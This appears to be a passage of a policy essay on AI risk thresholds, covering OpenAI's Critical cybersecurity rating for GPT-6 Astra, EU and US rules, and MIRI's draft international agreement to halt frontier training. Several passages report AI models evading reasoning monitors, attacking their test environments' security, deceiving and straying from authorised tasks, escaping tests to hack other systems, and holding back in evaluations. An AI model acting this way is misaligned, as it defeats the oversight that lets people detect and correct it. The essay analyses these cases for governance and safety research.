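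OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, but other work continued. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, and on 28 August it restarted a large run that it had paused. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

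The evidence for the rating was strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

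OpenAI also had better safeguards for Astra than for Sol. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%, so Sol let through almost five times as many. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have been better at recognising that the chance to attack was a test.

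OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, and it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI found this mostly by telling Astra to evade the monitors. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as Sol.

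Britain's AI Security Institute later said its tests supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reported on 1 December that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. GPT-6.2 Astra did it at a median cost of $168. Conditions favoured the models, since the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

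These results show that evaluators inside and outside a company can agree that a model has become dangerous in a particular way. They also show that there may be little warning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. A regulator that had treated this as a precursor would have had about four months before OpenAI's own tests gave cause for alarm about Astra.

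MIRI's criticism applies more clearly to what OpenAI did next. The company had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, yet on 18 August it was still saying that it needed an approach beyond the current one. It was working out what protection the model needed after building it, and then judged for itself whether the protection was good enough.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), adds that the model had shown more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision counts in favour of company standards because OpenAI gave up a planned product over misalignment, the risk that MIRI thinks evaluations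 handle worst. But the tests worked because the model misbehaved where testers could see it, so the decision is weak evidence that they would catch a model that hides its aims.

### Thresholds set by governments

The US government can stop a model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though a June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement and asks companies only for voluntary access to models before release.

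Outsiders do not know what threshold, if any, the department applied. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's models became safer in those 19 days or officials changed their minds. The episode shows that a government can be willing to interrupt a leading company's business, but it is not evidence that the government knew where the danger began.

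The European Union's published threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the calculations used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, but does not have to stop. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

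A compute threshold avoids some of the problems with evaluations because a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts. But the EU uses the threshold only to decide which models need closer attention. Officials still have to judge whether a developer has done enough, and much of the available guidance comes from the companies. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for the EU law and for state laws in California and New York.

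The Hugging Face break-in has also exposed a possible gap in the Act. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the Act is weakest before release, when MIRI thinks a misaligned model may already be dangerous.

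### The case for imperfect thresholds

Defenders of safety frameworks often describe them as if-then commitments. METR, which helped develop the idea, argued in 2023 that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what a developer should do if it does.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, argues for setting thresholds early because some safeguards take a long time to build, and a company that has not decided in advance what would worry it is more likely to improvise under pressure. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defends capability thresholds as a compromise between compute thresholds and limits on the probability of harm. Compute is easier to measure but only loosely related to danger. Limits on probability would be more direct, and aviation regulators use them, but those regulators have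 long records of failures to work from and AI developers do not. The Forum leaves open how anyone should determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and MIRI's criticism centers on that question.

Experts outside the industry broadly support thresholds but do not want companies to set them alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, mostly from an OECD network, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that only AI companies should set thresholds had the lowest average, at −1.43. Leaving the task to companies for now and to governments later averaged −1.03, and leaving it solely to governments averaged −0.42. Most respondents preferred to involve several parties. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had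 the most support, averaging 1.56.

Respondents agreed less on what thresholds should do. One of the most divisive questions was whether capability thresholds should determine when to pause development, and about 22% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. People outside the private sector tended to favour using compute to select models for closer scrutiny, with an average response of 0.79, while those in the private sector leaned slightly against it, at −0.17. Both groups agreed that the limits of evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply, though private-sector respondents agreed less strongly.

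The survey does not settle the dispute with MIRI. Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask whether thresholds were appropriate, and they warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds were. They also finished collecting answers in October 2024, seven months before Anthropic first used its stricter safeguards. Still, the results suggest that many experts see poor evaluations as a reason to involve more people and use several kinds of threshold, not to abandon thresholds.

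The main reply to MIRI from defenders of thresholds is that a threshold can be useful without marking the exact point of danger. It makes a company check for danger and act when it finds it, and the company can revise the threshold as it learns more. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 and OpenAI's delays to Astra are examples. Without a threshold, either company could have released its model sooner and with less protection.

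The pessimists can accept all this and still object that revision works only as long as people survive the mistakes. The companies have also loosened their safeguards as well as tightened them. OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face incident, while Anthropic withdrew a promise that might have become very burdensome to keep. In both companies, executives make the final decision, subject to board oversight.

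So far the defenders have the stronger argument on misuse, but not on misalignment. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model holds back in tests, the company should either overcome this or assume "a conservative upper bound" on its ability. But in the same document, OpenAI describes its elicitation results as a lower bound and gives no method for estimating an upper bound.

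## MIRI's draft agreement and its own compute thresholds

MIRI's Technical Governance Team presented its alternative to company thresholds in two documents, a research agenda in May 2025 and a draft international agreement that November. The agenda, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rejects three.

### Four responses to advanced AI

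Barnett and Scher expect that if governments keep leaving AI mostly to private companies, the companies will race each other and foreign states will steal their models. They doubt this arrangement can last, because governments will step in once private firms build systems that affect national security. They also doubt investment in defensive technology would keep people safe, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

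The US government could instead run a national project that races to build superintelligence and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. The project would have to stay ahead of China, avoid provoking a war, prevent theft and keep its own leaders from seizing power. It would also have to solve alignment quickly, and Barnett and Scher think the result would be extremely unlikely to do what its makers intended.

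Rival states might also slow each other down by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This works only if they can monitor each other's projects and act before a rival gains a decisive advantage. The projects would need security that stops terrorists but still lets foreign governments in.

Barnett and Scher favour building an off switch and later using it to begin a halt. They rate the risks of each course as follows, where "lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent:

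| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Leaving it to companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the two researchers' own judgements. The low rating for war seems optimistic, since the agreement MIRI later proposed allows military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

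A government could support an off switch without sharing MIRI's view of the danger, because the same powers would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models. If governments decided to use it, they would deal with any emergency first, such as a model that had escaped from its developer. They would then pause development for months or years while they set up a moratorium that might last decades. The United States could begin alone, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

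Someone still has to decide when to use the off switch, and that decision raises the same problem as capability thresholds. Barnett and Scher list its timing among their open questions, along with which abilities are most worrying and how many false alarms are acceptable. They add that humanity loses if the decision comes too late. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against waiting at all. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, they write that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer in time. The November agreement avoids the question because its halt starts as soon as the agreement takes effect.

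### What the agreement forbids

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would track chips and check training runs day to day. Other states would join later, and a state that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members.

The agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU begins closer scrutiny. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and an estimate of the compute, and give officials supervised access to its data. It then needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

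The agreement would let people keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 such models existed by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so governments could not recall those models. Governments could still prevent major changes to them, so the agreement bans post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10²³ FLOP.

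Like the book, the agreement also calls for limits on research. They cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient chips. Officials would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that ability safely, so the agreement establishes a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A government therefore does not have to prove what the model could do.

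The treaty on the book's website has the same limits but gives power to more states. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and makes most decisions by majority vote. Under this treaty, a training run counts as approved if officials have not replied within 30 days, although they can extend the deadline. This rule fits badly with the idea that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, and the November version drops it.

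### Finding the chips and checking their use

Under the agreement, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must sit in a monitored facility. This is twice the limit that the book gives as clearly safe, and it follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, so 16 of them do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take

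10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 730 days.

Few people would keep an illegal run going for two years. But the same chips could reach 10²² FLOP in a week, so someone could do a run that needs approval without inspectors knowing. A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 100,000 could do it in under three hours.

Governments would look for the largest groups of chips first. Scher and colleagues expect them to find groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. The largest sites are hard to hide because each H100 draws about 700 watts, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Inspectors would visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants in case one concealed a data centre. To find smaller sites, governments would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting,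 interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad.

This timetable allows two years to find groups of 16 to 100 chips, but the agreement gives states only 120 days to find and consolidate every group of more than 16, so one of the two deadlines has to change. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that groups of about 16 chips probably cannot be monitored reliably.

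New chips would be easier to track because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Officials would track each chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared facility. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they are, but owners of groups of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely.

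Inspectors would then have to check that the chips are running existing models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop built-in chip controls secure enough to replace inspectors. MIRI has since supported work on limiting the connections and published on how to detect training spread across hidden sites.

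The Executive Council must also approve any challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other government could still act on its own intelligence. But the treaty on the book's website is stronger on this point, because it requires only a majority to approve an inspection.

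### Whether MIRI's criticism applies to its own limits

MIRI objects to capability thresholds because nobody knows where the danger begins, but it admits that nobody knows how much training compute is too much either. It says that adopting the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in its draft agreement would mean "taking a gamble" that this is not enough compute to train superintelligence.

MIRI's team would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a compute limit, like the EU's, can apply before a model exists, and inspectors can check it. However, it doesn't account for the quality of the training data or how much computing a finished model uses to reason through a problem.

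MIRI also sets its compute limit well below the frontier. Developers have already trained dozens of models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe. If training methods stayed the same, a smaller run would be unlikely to produce anything much more dangerous. A company that sets a threshold above the capabilities of any existing model has no such evidence. The compute limit is therefore easier to defend than a capability threshold, as long as existing models are safe enough and methods do not improve much.

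In a November 2025 article, MIRI said it believed that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", but that they might be close to some dangerous abilities and that weak evaluations make this hard to judge. MIRI's 2026 summary of the agreement keeps the limits unchanged and does not say whether current models are dangerous.

That judgement needs another look. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and under the agreement people could keep using such a model if its developer had trained it in time. The rating does not prove MIRI wrong, because a model can be dangerous at hacking without being able to overpower humanity. Automated AI research is the more serious concern. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence by much. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding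 it hard to rule out such a speedup from its own model. If models can now do this research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask the models to do, and the draft gives little detail on how.

The other assumption, that methods will not improve much, holds only if the research ban works. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, a 10²⁴ FLOP run two years from now would match a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run using today's methods. DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI expected one to two years before any agreement took effect, so on these figures the limit could allow models at least as good as R1 almost from the start.

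The true rate may be much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a member of MIRI's team, compares models released between 2023 and 2025. It finds that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages the results. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200. After two years at a factor of 20 a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run would match what originally took 400 times as much compute, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

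Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that the method overestimates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks, but agreed that a factor of three was too low. Other estimates are nearer to three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists several estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates severalfold progress a year in the main stage of training.

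The estimates partly measure different things. The faster one includes gains from post-training and from using a strong model's output to train one that needs less compute. It is a good guide to how quickly the compute needed for known abilities falls, but it does not show that a 10²⁴ run could produce abilities that no model has ever had. MIRI also has some support from research described in MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost*, which found that most efficiency gains of the past decade came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If that remains true, a limit on compute would also reduce the gains from better methods.

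Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because they accept that progress in algorithms could make the agreement ineffective. If research were unrestricted and methods improved threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored groups of chips from 16 to about five after one year and two after the next. They would soon have to inspect home computers. A single discovery could also bring several years' worth of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

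The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 AI researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

Even if the ban held, officials would still have to judge what models can do. They could stop an approved run if it showed "worrisome" abilities or behaviour, but the agreement does not define "worrisome". They could evaluate new models and revise the compute limits based on the results. They could also let work they considered safe, such as medical AI, exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

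The agreement lets officials use evaluations both to tighten the rules and to loosen them. MIRI's criticism of evaluations matters much less when officials are tightening the rules, because the fixed limit still applies if a test misses a dangerous ability. But when officials raise the limit or grant an exemption because of a good test result, they rely on it in the way Barnett and Thiergart say nobody should. If evaluations could only lower the limits, the agreement would avoid most of MIRI's criticism, though officials would still need some other basis for exemptions.

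The consensus rule makes the limits difficult to loosen, which Scher and colleagues count as a strength, but also difficult to tighten. The head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

The halt can end only when someone decides it is safe to resume development. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for this, including an alignment field that has solved problems reliably for years and wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. Officials would then have to answer the question that MIRI says nobody can answer now, but they would have had perhaps decades to prepare.

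### Objections to the agreement

A government might sign the agreement and build superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a thousand of them could reach the banned level in 12 days. They argue that a large project needs many people, any of whom might report it, and that whistleblowers would be common in a world alarmed enough to sign the agreement. But they allow lighter inspections at sensitive military and intelligence sites, where a government would be most likely to hide such a project.

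A state could also break the agreement openly. It would already have the chips, so other states would have little time to stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more. The team decided against this because people would lose the use of existing AI, and it trusts inspections and the threat of force to be enough. The plan therefore relies heavily on governments acting within days, even though MIRI criticizes the companies for learning of dangers too late.

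Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last more than five years if necessary, though they accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues say this might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but they doubt it because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

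A long halt would delay any benefits from more capable AI. The team admits this but points out that people would keep today's models and could still develop narrow systems for medicine or driving. That reply is reasonable for problems that narrow systems can solve, but people who are ill now might die waiting for treatments that only a more general system would have found. The team argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt despite these losses.

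The agreement would also give governments a great deal of power to monitor researchers' jobs, track chips and decide which ideas people may publish. Scher and colleagues answer that without the agreement, one to ten people would probably control superintelligence, and that limits on officials' authority could reduce abuse of this power. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it.

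The draft agreement does less to reassure countries outside the council. A state that left the agreement would have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. Any member could attack a country that it credibly believed was building superintelligence, if sanctions and other pressure had failed or there was no time for them. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

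Finally, no government currently wants such an agreement. MIRI does not dispute this, but replies in its summary that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly produces it. In the meantime, MIRI suggests smaller steps. The United States and China could promise not to use AI to attack power grids and hospitals, then set up hotlines, notify each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together. These steps would be useful even if no halt followed. But each year spent on them would weaken the agreement as drafted, because better AI methods keep increasing what a developer can build with 10²⁴ FLOP.
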